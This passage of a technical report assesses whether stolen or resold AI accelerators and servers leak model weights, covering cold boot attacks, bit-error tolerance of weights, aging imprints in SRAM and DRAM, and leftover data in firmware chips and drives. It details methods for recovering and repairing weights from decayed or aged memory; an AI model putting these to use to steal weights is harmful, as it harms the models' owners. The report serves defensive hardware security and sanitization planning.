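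The lack of a published cold boot attack on GPUs is some evidence that the attack is difficult, because researchers have looked for weaknesses in GPUs for well over a decade and a working attack would have made a good paper. But they have had other reasons not to pursue it. Most of them focus on attacks by customers who share a cloud server, and such customers never touch the hardware. Researchers have also lacked an open platform for testing recent graphics memory.

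Nobody has shown that the attack is impossible either. Doing so would require measuring how quickly current GDDR and HBM lose data without power, and proving that the accelerator overwrites every cell before outside software can read it. The wipe at reset comes close to meeting the second requirement for an H100 in confidential mode, but a graphics card with ECC off may meet neither.

Soldered chips, sealed packages and signed firmware make an attack more expensive, but a wealthy attacker might still pay for it. Overwriting the memory at startup prevents an attacker from recovering data by restarting the device, and once the memory has lost its charge, no method that depends on that charge can recover anything. An owner who has to choose among these protections should rely on overwriting and loss of charge.

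### The buyer, the repair shop and the thief

A buyer who receives an accelerator weeks after its last power cut can't recover data by removing the chips, bypassing the firmware or freezing the board, because the charge in the memory cells has long since drained away. Volt Boot doesn't work either, because the SRAM lost its data when the board left the server. Such a buyer could recover data only from parts that keep it without power or from permanent changes in the memory cells.

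Most repair shops are in the same position, since a board usually spends at least a day in transit. The manufacturer's own shop might be able to sign firmware that skips the clearing at startup, but the charge would be gone by then. An on-site technician, however, may put the board into a test machine within a few minutes of shutdown, when some cells may still hold data. If that machine starts the board with ECC on, it probably overwrites whatever is left. An owner who doesn't want to depend on this can run a wipe before the technician arrives or, if the board no longer responds, leave it unplugged for an hour before handing it over.

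A thief with access to a running rack could try any method of reading the memory, including some that don't need a power cut. Restarting a server without interrupting its power would leave the accelerator's memory fully charged, so only the clearing at startup would protect the data. Removing the accelerator would be a poor choice, because the thief would have to detach a heavy module from its heat sink and install it in another server before the memory cells lost their charge. The thief could not easily slow that loss by cooling the memory, which sits under a lid next to a hot processor.

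Other parts of the server are easier targets, starting with the drives. If the owner has encrypted them, the key is usually in main memory, and *Lest We Remember* shows that a thief can recover it from chilled modules even after some of the bits have decayed.

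## How much of a model survives when memory has decayed

A thief who reads partly decayed memory gets a copy with some bits wrong. One wrong bit makes an encryption key useless, but the thief can often repair the key because software usually keeps it in memory in an expanded form. *Recovering AES Keys with a Deep Cold Boot Attack* (Zimerman, Nachmani and Wolf, 2021) explains that a 256-bit key for AES, a widely used cipher, expands to 1,920 bits, and a fixed rule connects the extra bits to the original ones. It cites an older algorithm that recovered 99.4% of such keys after 65% of the 1s had decayed to 0s, but none at 70%.

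No such rule connects a model's weights, so a thief can't calculate a damaged weight from the others. But a model doesn't need every weight to be exact. Developers often round weights from 16 bits to 8 to save memory, and the model still works. A copy with errors might therefore still be worth stealing.

### The one published recovery

*DeepFreeze* appears to describe the only published cold boot attack that recovered a model. Researchers in Singapore attacked a Raspberry Pi Model B+ while it was supplying models to Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small plug-in accelerator. They read the Raspberry Pi's main memory, not the accelerator's own. The closest equivalent in a data center is the copy of the weights in a server's main memory.

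The paper calls this memory SRAM, but it is DRAM. The retailer Rapid Online lists 512 megabytes of SDRAM, a type of DRAM, in its product sheet *Raspberry Pi Model B+*. Won, Park and colleagues (2021) also described their Raspberry Pi attack as one on SDRAM in *Practical cold boot attack on IoT device*. According to Won and Bhasin, in *Are Cold Boot Attacks Still Feasible*, the memory is stacked on top of the processor and can't be separated from it, so the researchers had to restart the same device under their own software, as someone attacking HBM would.

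The attackers chilled the memory with an air duster, swapped the computer's SD card for their own, and restarted it with a program that copied out the memory before anything cleared it. The equipment cost less than $10. Encrypting the model files didn't prevent the attack, because Intel's software had to decrypt them in main memory before sending the model to the accelerator.

The researchers then had to find the model in the copied memory. Its architecture was a text file in a standard format, so they searched for the markers at its start and end and corrected misspelled words with a syntax checker and a dictionary. This worked in all 100 attempts on each model. From the architecture, they knew how many weights to expect, so they looked for a run of that many 32-bit numbers that didn't read as text and lay mostly between −5 and 5.

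Researchers recovered 99.96% of the bits at −30°C, 99% at −20°C and 62% at −10°C, where chance alone would give 50%. If half the cells initially held charge, the 38% error rate at −10°C means that about three-quarters of those cells had drained. A ten-degree difference therefore separated a copy with 1% errors from one that was nearly useless, so a model's tolerance for errors gives an attacker little extra time.

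The six test models were small image classifiers, based on designs from *Terminal Brain Damage* by Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019). The researchers also borrowed that paper's measure of damage, the relative accuracy drop:

(accuracy of the original − accuracy of the copy) / accuracy of the original

At −30°C, the largest drop was 0.5% of the original accuracy, so a model that had been right 80% of the time would still be right at least 79.6% of the time.

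It isn't clear how many errors those copies contained. The researchers give an error rate of 0.04%, but they also report that 0.00027% of 1s flipped to 0 and 0.000009% of 0s flipped to 1. Hong and colleagues' version of the smallest design has about 22,000 weights, or 700,000 bits. The lower rates would flip about one of those bits, and a 0.04% rate would flip about 280. If the lower rates are right, the test shows very little about error tolerance.

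The researchers also tried higher error rates from *Lest We Remember*. With 1% of 1s and 0.1% of 0s flipped, models lost up to 70% of their original accuracy, which would reduce 80% accuracy to 24%. To repair these copies, the researchers set implausibly large or small weights to zero and then used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. With 10,000 unlabeled images from a different dataset, the better of two distillation methods cut the loss to between 3% and 8%.

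*DeepFreeze* also compares distillation with training the same architecture from scratch on a tenth of the original training data. On three of the designs, training from scratch lost at least 34% of the original accuracy, while repairing the stolen weights by distillation lost 7% or less. This suggests that the damaged weights were still useful, although some of the advantage may have come from the original model's outputs. Distillation requires those outputs, which the buyer of a retired accelerator could get only if the owner still offered the model to the public. Even then, a public service may not reveal the probability of each possible answer, which the method uses.

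The researchers ran the attack five times at −30°C and took a majority vote on each bit, but the error rate stayed at about 0.04% because the same cells kept failing. In principle, a thief could find those cells by writing a known pattern to the memory afterward, letting it decay under the same conditions, and checking for errors. The thief would then know which bits of the stolen copy to distrust.

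There seems to have been no later cold boot recovery of a model. The passage on cold boot attacks in *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, discusses encryption keys and other sensitive information but not models.

### How many weights an error rate damages

If each bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the share of n-bit weights with at least one wrong bit is

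1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the three recovery rates in *DeepFreeze*.

| Temperature | Wrong bits | Damaged 8-bit weights | Damaged 16-bit weights | Damaged 32-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30°C | 0.04% | 0.32% | 0.64% | 1.3% |
| −20°C | 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 27.5% |
| −10°C | 38% | 97.8% | 99.95% | almost all |

For a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, even the lowest error rate would damage about 450 million weights if errors were independent. Real errors aren't fully independent. If they cluster, fewer weights are damaged, but each damaged weight has more wrong bits.

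### Why exponent bits matter most

The effect of a wrong bit depends on its position. Many large models use a 16-bit format called BF16, which has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a number e, and seven mantissa bits m that hold the digits. Its value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) calculates how a flipped bit changes a weight. A flip in the mantissa changes the weight by at most half its size, and a flip in the sign bit only reverses its sign. Flipping exponent bit k, counting from zero, multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^k). For example, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 produces about 1.7 × 10^38, which is large enough to swamp everything else the model calculates.

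Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 is much less harmful than the reverse, because it only moves the weight toward zero. Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in five small image classifiers and found over 1.5 million flips that reduced accuracy by more than a tenth, all of them from 0 to 1. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026), Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues at AMD found a similar asymmetry, mainly by corrupting the intermediate values that models calculate as they run. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, rose 30-fold when the lowest exponent bit was stuck at 1 in 5% of the values. The same bit stuck at 0 did no harm at any rate they tested.

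In the regions of a DRAM chip where empty cells read as 0, nearly all errors change a 1 to a 0, so errors in a weight's exponent shrink the weight. The dangerous errors, which enlarge weights, are almost all in the regions where empty cells read as 1.

A thief could repair the worst bit errors without knowing the original weights. The highest exponent bit is 0 in any BF16 weight with magnitude below 2, which covers nearly all weights in a typical model. Setting that bit to 0 everywhere would exactly restore any of these weights in which it was the only error, and would leave no weight with magnitude 2 or more. Smaller errors would remain, such as a flip in a lower exponent bit that turns 0.004 into about 1.

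Other number formats limit the damage a flipped bit can do. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so one flip can change it by at most about half its range. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)* (2026) reports tests on language models whose weights have only one bit each. One kept its accuracy until more than 5% of the bits were wrong, and a version that did its other calculations at higher precision kept it until 2%. With 10% wrong, the first was right 66% of the time on a two-way choice, and the second did no better than chance. Compressing a model to save memory may therefore leave behind a copy that tolerates more decay, although the compressed model may be less capable than the original.

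### Error tests on larger models

Tests on language models with billions of weights give very different estimates of how many errors the models can tolerate. Ko and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights began to fail when one bit in 10 billion was wrong. At one in a billion, every run did no better than guessing. That error rate is 400,000 times lower than the 0.04% in *DeepFreeze*. ResNet-50, an image classifier, withstood a rate of one in a billion. The researchers suggest that a language model carries one extreme value from layer to layer and mixes it into its processing of other words.

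That result overstates how much memory decay would hinder a thief. Ko and colleagues also flipped bits in the intermediate values, which a thief running a stolen model would recalculate. A smaller Llama model with about 1 billion weights had 156 billion of these values, so most errors landed in them. The thief could also repair the weights before using them. Ko and colleagues tested a repair method that replaces a badly damaged number with a typical one from the right range, and it kept Llama 3.1 close to normal at an error rate about a thousand times higher. However, their method uses extra information stored with the data, which a thief would not have.

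In *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*, Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in different types of bit affect three language models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They flipped BF16 bits at a rate of 0.1%, more than twice the 0.04% in *DeepFreeze*, and measured the remaining accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With errors only in the mantissa, the worst-affected model kept 94% of its original accuracy. With errors only in the sign bit it kept 84%, and with errors only in the exponent 38%, which is probably close to what guessing would score. A thief who could repair the exponents might therefore have a usable copy at error rates like those in the −30°C test. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large model recovered from decayed memory.

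Error correction could remove many errors before the thief sees them. On current GPUs, each block of 256 data bits typically has 16 extra bits, enough to correct one error and detect two. If 0.04% of the bits were wrong, about 10% of blocks would have one error, which the memory controller could correct, and only 0.55% would have more. At a 1% error rate, 76% of blocks would have more than one error. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a further layer of correction inside the HBM. But restarting an accelerator with ECC on probably overwrites its memory, so error correction would help only a thief who found a way to prevent that.

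The small classifiers in *DeepFreeze* are a poor guide to these larger models for other reasons too. They stored weights as 32-bit numbers, in which a quarter of the bits belong to the exponent, compared with half in BF16. They also chose one of ten labels for each image, whereas a language model writes a long answer word by word, so a small early error can affect everything after it. Distilling the classifiers took a few thousand images, but distilling a large language model would probably take far more text and computing power, and the owner might notice someone requesting that many answers.

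### Models split across accelerators

Even a perfect copy of one accelerator's memory may contain only a fraction of a large model. A 1-terabyte model spread evenly over eight accelerators leaves 125 gigabytes on each. Operators can split a model by giving each accelerator a slice of every layer or a block of consecutive layers. Either way, a thief with one accelerator can't run the model without rebuilding the other seven-eighths.

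A fragment is more useful if the rest of the model is public. *DeepFreeze* tested three larger image models whose early layers came from public versions, so the attacker had to recover only the final layers. After distillation, the repaired models lost less than 10% of their original accuracy. A thief could do something similar with a language model adapted from a public one. *GPUBreach* (2026) shows that simple statistics on each layer's weights, taken from a running GPU, are enough to identify the public model. Developers who train their own models and keep them private don't face this risk.

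If many servers ran the same model with the same split, a buyer could collect the parts from different servers. Buying accelerators at random, the buyer would need on average

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 22

of them to have all eight parts, and every one would have to be readable. If the owner sells an eight-accelerator server whole, the buyer gets all the parts at once.

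## Whether weights stored for months leave a permanent trace

Holding the same bit for months might cause a lasting physical change in a memory cell, which neither a few days without power nor one quick overwrite would remove. This possibility is the main argument for destroying accelerators that have held valuable weights, and it seems to be the reason for Australia's control ISM-0835. Researchers have recovered long-held data from SRAM many times, but nobody seems to have tried with DRAM, where most accelerators keep their weights.

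### Early rules and early warnings

US government guides from the early 1990s treated RAM as easy to sanitize. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Data Remanence in Automated Information Systems* (1991) listed overwriting and removing the power as approved ways to clear or purge RAM. The Naval Information Systems Management Center's *Remanence Security Guidebook* (1993) told staff to remove the power for at least 30 seconds and warned that batteries or capacitors could keep SRAM powered after shutdown.

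Neither guide's instructions for RAM depended on how long it had held its data. For plated-wire memory, an older magnetic type, the 1991 guide's limits on overwriting did depend on how long information had stayed in one location.

In 1995, Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist in New Zealand, asked internet users whether anyone could recover data from RAM after a power cut, and summarized the replies in a post titled *Not-so-volatile volatile memory*. He discussed the subject briefly in a 1996 paper that was mostly about disks, and at length in *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (2001). His most striking example was a 1980s security module for processing bank PINs, whose SRAM still held the master encryption keys almost intact when someone switched it on. Gutmann thought newer SRAM was less likely to show the effect so clearly. Most of his other evidence came from research on how chips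 wear out, and few of those studies had tried to recover data.

### How a stored bit could change a chip

The best-supported mechanism is bias temperature instability in transistors. A transistor's gate controls the current through the silicon beneath it, and a thin insulating layer separates the two. While the gate voltage keeps the transistor on, charge gradually gets trapped in and around the insulator. This raises the threshold voltage needed to turn the transistor on and makes the transistor slower. Heat and higher voltage speed up the trapping. Some of the charge escapes once the voltage is gone, but according to *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning* (2023), it is still unclear whether transistors recover fully.

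In an SRAM cell, this wear depends on the data. Storing a 1 keeps two of the cell's transistors on, and storing a 0 keeps a different two on. When the power returns, the less worn half of the cell tends to set the bit, so the cell tends to start with the opposite of the value it held for months. An attacker can read the trace by switching the chip on repeatedly and recording the starting values before anything overwrites them.

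A DRAM cell has one transistor, which is on only when the chip opens that row, whichever bit the cell holds. If refresh and ordinary reading each open a row about 30 times a second, for 50 nanoseconds at a time, the transistor is on for about eight seconds a month, whereas an SRAM cell keeps transistors on all month. A charged DRAM cell still keeps a steady voltage across the insulators in its transistor and capacitor, which could leave some mark. Gutmann judged that the capacitor's leakage and breakdown behavior changed too little to help recover data.

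Hot carriers could also leave a trace in both SRAM and DRAM. These are electrons that a strong electric field accelerates until some lodge in the insulator. Gutmann explains that this happens almost entirely while transistors switch, so a bit that just sits in a cell causes little of it. But he cites a study in which a memory cell's signal voltage shifted by several hundred millivolts within minutes. The shift was greatest when a 1 followed repeated reading or writing of a 0. An accelerator's workload is fairly similar, since it may read the same weights dozens of times a second for months. However, chips of that period ran at 2.5 to 5 volts, while HBM runs at little more than 1 volt, which produces far fewer hot carriers. The trapped charge can take anywhere from nanoseconds to days to escape.

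Sodium ions left over from manufacturing can also drift through the insulator under an electric field, with noticeable effects after minutes to hours at 50 to 100°C. This could happen in either kind of memory, but Gutmann considered it an unlikely source of data because the contamination occurs only at randomly scattered defects.

Metal atoms also move when a strong current pushes them along a wire. This electromigration can reveal which signals the wire carried most often, even years later. Because a stored bit draws almost no current, electromigration should not mark idle cells in SRAM or DRAM. Gutmann was concerned about cryptographic processors that repeatedly send the same key through the same circuits, whereas the wires in an accelerator carry a stream of different weights.

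### Recovering data from aged SRAM

For *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022), Hovanes, Zhong and Guin stored a black-and-white picture in six commercial SRAM chips and kept them at 85°C. Every two hours, they switched the chips on ten times and compared the starting values with those they had recorded when the chips were new. They could recover part of the picture after four hours, and a clear impression of it from one chip after 12. They do not report what percentage of the bits they recovered.

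About half the cells provide no information in this test, because the wear pushes them further toward a value they already tended to take. These cells differ from chip to chip, so Hovanes and colleagues took a majority vote across several chips that had held the same picture, which made the picture clearer.

A buyer of used hardware would not normally know how its memory started up when new. Tisha, Odom and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Secrets*, approximated that original behavior by wearing the other half of each cell as well. They recorded the starting values of the used memory, then filled it with 1s for two hours and 0s for two hours at 100°C, and repeated this cycle three times. This left the two halves of each cell about equally worn, so the cell behaved roughly as it had when new and could serve as the reference.

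Tisha and colleagues recovered 20.98% of their test picture from one copy, 56.29% from four copies and 99.08% from 32 copies. If each copy revealed a random 21% of the bits, independently of the others, four would reveal 1 − 0.79⁴, or 61%, so the additional copies helped almost as much as independent copies would. However, all 32 copies were on two chips that had aged in the same laboratory. Copies from servers with different histories might not combine as well.

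McMahan, Cui and colleagues, in *Challenging On-Chip SRAM Security with Boot-State Statistics*, tested the SRAM in three microcontrollers by writing the same 2,048 bits about 100,000 times in a heated environment. About 13% of the cells varied in their starting value, and only these shifted measurably. Using all three chips, they predicted 27.3% of the bits correctly and 3.8% wrongly, and made no prediction for the rest. When they measured one chip daily for a week, the average varying cell moved by only 1.5%, so the wear did not fade quickly.

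The highest recovery rates from a single copy come from chips that researchers aged at raised voltage. In *UnTrustZone*, Mahmod and Hicks imprinted data in 13 devices from eight manufacturers and recovered it with up to 98% accuracy. They reached 96% on one microcontroller after 16 hours at 85°C and 4.8 volts, four times its normal voltage. At normal voltage and the same temperature, they saw no significant change, and they say that ordinary use takes decades to leave an exploitable trace. *The Art of SRAM Security* describes using deliberate aging to hide secret messages in a processor's cache.

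The "decades" estimate is hard to reconcile with the image that Hovanes and colleagues recovered after hours at 85°C, apparently without raising the voltage. The two studies used different chips and different measurements. Mahmod and Hicks filled the memory with 0s and counted how many cells started as 1, which mostly detects cells that have flipped. Hovanes and colleagues compared each cell with its own earlier behavior over ten starts, which can detect smaller shifts and so better indicates what a patient attacker might learn.

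### Recovering data from rented FPGAs

Cloud companies rent FPGAs to successive customers, wiping them in between. In *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) showed that traces of data can remain after the wipe. On FPGAs rented from Amazon, they held 64 random bits steady on 64 stretches of internal wiring for 200 hours. They then loaded a circuit that measured how long signals took to cross the same stretches, each of which passes through many transistors. Over the next 25 hours, the timing of stretches that had held a 1 drifted as their transistors recovered, which distinguished them from stretches that had held a 0.

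The imprint was weaker on used hardware. On a new board at 60°C, 200 hours shifted the timing of the longest stretches by 10 to 11 picoseconds. On Amazon's machines, which may have been up to four years old, the shift was at most 2 picoseconds. When the researchers inverted the bits on the new board, stretches that had held a 1 returned to their original timing within 30 to 50 hours, but those that had held a 0 took more than 200 hours.

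This attack reads wiring, and the attacker has to know where the secret data was. Drewes and colleagues did not try to read the FPGA's small SRAM tables because the imprint there was too faint for a sensor built inside the chip. They describe an earlier experiment in which Zick and colleagues held data in such tables for 922 hours at high temperature, left the board without power for several weeks, and then read the imprint using a very precise external oscillator. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to the case of a retired accelerator, because the trace survived weeks in storage and the attacker had the board on a bench. But a GPU does not let its buyer load a custom timing circuit, so an attacker would need another way to take the measurement.

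### The missing test on DRAM

No comparable experiment on DRAM, GDDR or HBM appears to have been published. Gutmann cites one study that stressed DRAM and found noticeable effects in the address buffers and sense amplifiers but did not examine individual storage cells. Each sense amplifier serves hundreds of rows, so any wear in it reflects a mixture of their data.

A trace in DRAM would also be harder to read than one in SRAM. Wear in an SRAM cell affects the value it takes at power-up, but a drained DRAM cell is empty whatever it held before. An attacker would have to measure a subtler effect, such as a slight change in how long each cell keeps its charge. Measuring this requires turning off refresh, which ordinary GPU software does not allow.

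### What this means for accelerators

The SRAM experiments apply most directly to accelerators such as Groq's and Cerebras's, which can keep weights in the same SRAM cells for as long as a model is in use. Hovanes and colleagues got a clear picture from a chip after 12 hours of stress. A chip that runs at around 70°C for six months is under stress for about 360 times as long, though at a lower temperature than theirs, so it may carry an imprint. A buyer could read the imprint only if nothing overwrote the SRAM at startup.

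On a GPU, the SRAM holds constantly changing weights and user data. McMahan and colleagues tested a milder case of such change by inverting the data in one of every five writes. The leak was 8.9 thousandths of a bit per cell above what random data would show, compared with about 129 thousandths in their main test. They analyzed the two tests differently, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but changing data evidently weakens the imprint a great deal.

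Weights stay in the same GDDR or HBM cells at high temperature while the accelerator constantly reads them, which makes a permanent trace more likely if DRAM can hold one. Replacing the model would weaken that trace because the new weights start to imprint their own pattern, and a software update or restart may weaken it by loading the same weights at different addresses. Weights also sit next to constantly changing user data, so an attacker has to work out which cells held what. However, identical servers running the same software probably place a model in the same way, which would help an attacker combine their traces.

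Once the weights have been removed, any imprint they left fades faster if the chip is hot. Gutmann reports that aged SRAM recovered its normal reading speed in about an hour and a half at 75°C, three days at 50°C, nearly two months at 20°C and roughly three years at 0°C. A chip that goes straight from its last job to a cool storeroom may keep an imprint for weeks. If it spends its last few days running hot on other data, much of the imprint should fade.

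### How weak a trace could be and still matter

An attacker with one accelerator needs a strong trace. In tests by Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues, errors in just 0.1% of bits seriously damaged language models when they fell in the exponents, though an attacker might be able to repair some of the damage. To keep errors to 0.1%, the attacker would have to read each bit from a single copy with 99.9% accuracy, far better than anyone has achieved, even with SRAM at raised voltage.

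Many copies of the same weights change the result. Suppose that each copy lets the attacker guess each bit correctly with probability ½ + d, and that errors in different copies are independent. When d is small, a majority vote gets only 0.1% of bits wrong if the number of copies is about

N ≈ 2.4 / d²

| Copies of the same weights | Accuracy needed from each copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 11 | 87.5% |
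| 101 | about 65% |
| 1,001 | about 55% |
| 10,001 | about 51.5% |

A buyer who acquired 10,000 accelerators that had all served one model, split into eight parts, would have 1,250 copies of each part. Readings of the trace would then need to be correct a little over 54% of the time.

McMahan and colleagues' measurements show where SRAM falls on this scale. From the used chip's starting values alone, an attacker could learn at most 63.5 thousandths of a bit per cell. If p is the probability of guessing a bit correctly, and the leak is spread evenly over all cells, the information per cell is

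I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which gives a p of about 65%. One copy would have a third of its bits wrong and would be useless as a model, but about a hundred copies might be enough. In another test, they wrote data once and then only read it, as an accelerator does with weights. That leak was just 2.9 thousandths of a bit above the random baseline, or about 53% accuracy, which would require some 2,400 copies. This result came from one small chip, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion from it.

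These estimates overstate the attacker's chances. McMahan and colleagues found the same striped pattern of preferred starting values in every chip they tested, so real copies share some errors. The attacker also has to align billions of bits across machines, and the owner may have loaded the weights differently on each one.

A much fainter trace would be enough to confirm that a known model had been in the memory. An 80-gigabyte memory has 640 billion bits. If just 50.001% of them tended toward the values in a particular file, the match would be 16 standard deviations above chance, before allowing for patterns that all models share. This could reveal which model a company was running, but only to an attacker who already had the weights.

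### Whether the owner can remove a trace

An imprint from aging may be removable. The procedure that Tisha and colleagues used to recover data also removed the imprint, since the cells behaved roughly as if they were new after 12 hours of alternating 1s and 0s at 100°C. If an owner ran a similar procedure before selling the chip, a buyer could recover much less. Drewes and colleagues likewise suggest that FPGA customers invert their sensitive data or keep the device for a while after erasing it.

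Gutmann advised flipping stored bits regularly to prevent the imprint, but he considered this impractical for large amounts of data. An operator could get part of the benefit by loading weights at a different offset each time a server restarts. It could also run retired accelerators on changing random data for several days while they are still hot. Nobody has published a test of how long this would take to work on an accelerator. If a few days are enough, even a proven trace in HBM would be a weak reason to destroy working boards.

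### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could look for a permanent trace in DRAM with the same kind of FPGA board they have used to test HBM2's retention.

1. Turn off ECC and measure how long each cell in a 4-gigabyte stack holds a 1 and a 0 without refresh. Repeat this several times, because the retention time of some cells changes at random.
2. Fill half of the stack with a random pattern and leave it there for three months at 85°C, with normal refresh, reading it about 30 times a second. Write new random data to the other half every minute.
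3. Cut the power and store the board at room temperature for a week.
4. Measure the cells again and have a second team, which has not seen the pattern, try to guess it. The team should first work without the measurements from step 1, as a buyer would have to, and then with them.

The half that held the fixed pattern has about 17 billion cells, so even 50.002% accuracy would be about five standard deviations above chance. If the team did no better than that, an attacker using the same method would need around six billion copies of the weights. That would make the attack impractical, but it would not rule out recovery by a laboratory that could examine the insulators directly.

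If the result is positive, the researchers would need a second run to find out how long an owner needs to erase the trace. In that run, they would overwrite the fixed pattern with changing data for one, three and ten days before cutting the power. Groq or Cerebras could run the equivalent test on their retired chips by comparing the SRAM's values at power-up with the weights they know it held.

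## Firmware chips, drives and other parts that keep data without power

Supporters of all three views agree that cutting the power does not erase a drive or a flash chip. They disagree about how much non-volatile memory an accelerator has and whether it holds anything worth stealing. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organization knows where its information is, and warn that one that doesn't will probably lose control of some media holding sensitive data. An accelerator's owner has to get most of that knowledge from the manufacturer.

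### Non-volatile memory on the accelerator

A data center GPU stores its startup firmware in flash memory. Nvidia's GPUs also have the InfoROM, where the firmware and driver store the serial number, some settings and a history of memory faults. According to NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics*, the GPU reports one error code when it records a replaced memory row in the InfoROM and another when the recording fails. The count of replaced rows shown to an operator is the number of InfoROM entries. These entries identify the bad rows but don't include their contents, so a buyer could learn that the memory was failing but nothing about the model.

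Customers' programs have no ordinary way to put weights into firmware chips. According to NVIDIA's *Security* chapter for its eight-GPU DGX H100 and H200 servers, they reject firmware images without a valid signature.

A statement of volatility from the manufacturer would be better evidence, but Nvidia does not appear to have published one for any data center GPU. In *P6000 letter of volatility*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a customer asked for a list of the memories on a workstation card, what each one stores, whether users can access it and how to erase it. Another post, *Statement or Letter of Volatility*, contains the same request for six other cards. Nvidia may send such letters privately to large customers.

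Two public documents cover similar hardware. Dell's *Precision T7610 Statement of Volatility*, for an older workstation, describes the graphics card's firmware chip as storing only setup information that users cannot access. NVIDIA's (2025) certificate of volatility for Jetson Thor covers a computer module with a built-in GPU. The module's 128 gigabytes of DRAM are cleared when the power is switched off. It also has a 64-megabyte flash chip for startup code and a 256-byte memory with information about the module. Even if someone filled the flash chip with weights, it would hold less than 0.05% of a 140-gigabyte model.

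Nvidia gives commands for erasing both non-volatile chips on the Jetson, but warns that once the flash chip is erased, the module cannot restart until someone reinstalls the firmware. Erasing the 256-byte memory also breaks the normal reinstallation process. An owner who wants to resell an accelerator would do better to reinstall the manufacturer's official firmware, which replaces the code without disabling the board.

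This evidence favors the view that the board itself poses little risk, since its non-volatile parts are small and their normal contents are harmless. But the evidence comes partly from an old workstation card and an embedded module, so an owner of highly valuable weights should still ask the manufacturer for a letter covering the exact board model.

### Non-volatile memory in the server

Server manufacturers publish more. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a GPU server (copyright 2021), lists dozens of parts with their sizes and purposes. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility* (2024) covers a GPU server it builds for Nutanix and explains how to clear each part. Neither lists the GPUs. Dell says it omits optional components not soldered to the motherboard.

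The table combines these two statements with Nvidia's documentation and the usual functions of each part.

| Part | What it can hold | Who can write to it | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator firmware flash | startup code | the manufacturer, through signed updates | reinstall official firmware |
| InfoROM | serial number, settings, fault records | driver and firmware | no public procedure found |
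| Motherboard firmware flash | startup code, sometimes settings | firmware updates | hardware programmer |
| Management controller's flash | firmware, logs, network settings, accounts | administrators, through the controller | manufacturer's software tool |
| Security chip (TPM) | encryption keys | operating system | setup menu |
| Storage controller's backup flash | data on its way to the drives | the controller, when power fails | ask the manufacturer |
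| Network card | firmware, settings | administrators | reinstall firmware, restore defaults |
| Front-panel flash | service tag, copies of event logs | management controller | ask the manufacturer |
| Local drives | complete copies of weights and customer data | any program with permission | sanitize command or cryptographic erase |

The management controller is a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when its main processor is off. It can hold passwords, internal network addresses and logs of who connected. None of this would let a buyer run the model, but it could help someone attack the owner's other machines, which may still hold the weights.

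Manufacturers differ on whether these parts hold user data. The XE8545's management controller has 8 gigabytes of flash storage, and Dell says user programs and the operating system cannot write to it during normal operation. Supermicro lists an 8-gigabyte chip on its control module as holding user data. Both can be right, because an administrator can save a password or network address to the controller without running any program on the server.

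One manufacturer's statements can differ. Supermicro's 2024 statement lists "No" for user data in the motherboard's firmware flash, but its *Statement of Volatility* (2023), for three other server models, lists "Yes". Supermicro classifies the memory that stores startup settings as volatile and clears it by removing mains power and the battery for two minutes. Dell classifies the same kind of memory as non-volatile because a battery powers it. An owner who searched each statement for "non-volatile" would treat this memory differently in the two companies' servers.

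Dell's statement is most misleading about the storage controller, which keeps up to 4 gigabytes of data in DRAM on its way to the drives. If the power fails, the controller copies this data to 8 gigabytes of backup flash. Dell again answers "No" to whether user programs can write to the flash. This is literally true, since only the controller writes to it, but the data comes from users' files. If the server loses power while saving a model, up to 2 billion weights at two bytes each could end up in the flash. Operators can avoid this by shutting the server down normally before cutting its power.

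Some network cards are computers with their own storage. Nvidia's BlueField-3, for example, runs Linux and can have about 128 gigabytes of flash, almost enough for the whole 140-gigabyte model. The flash normally holds only system software, but an owner should wipe it like any other drive. Network switches also have drives, mainly for their operating system and settings. Nvidia says the erase command on its InfiniBand switches performs both a secure erase and a cryptographic erase.

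### Where weights end up on local drives

A drive can hold an entire model, ready to run. A DGX H100 has eight data drives of 3.84 terabytes each, so a 140-gigabyte model takes up less than half a percent of their combined space. Operators have little reason to delete old models, so copies can accumulate for years.

A server that always loads its weights from central storage may also hold copies on its own drives, even if nobody deliberately saved them there. The Linux program cachefilesd keeps local copies of files the server has read over the network. NVIDIA's *Managing Self-Encrypting Drives* lists stopping cachefilesd as the first step in erasing a DGX's data drives.

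The operating system has its own drives, which are easy to overlook. Popular software for downloading models saves them in the user's home directory by default, and on many servers that directory is on the operating system's drive. That drive may also hold data that the system moved out of DRAM when memory ran short, or a copy of a program's memory saved after a crash.

On recent DGX systems, the data drives generally form a RAID 0 array, which splits each file into small pieces and spreads them over all the drives. A buyer of one drive from a set of eight would get about an eighth of each large file, but a buyer of the whole server would get all the data.

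### Commands for wiping drives

Overwriting every address on a solid-state drive can leave old data behind. The drive must erase flash cells before it can write to them again, and it can only erase them in large blocks. So when a program overwrites a file, the drive writes the new data to fresh cells and marks the old ones for later erasure. The drive also has more flash than it makes available to the user. A 3.84-terabyte drive often contains about 4.4 terabytes of flash, and the hidden 0.56 terabytes can hold four copies of the example model.

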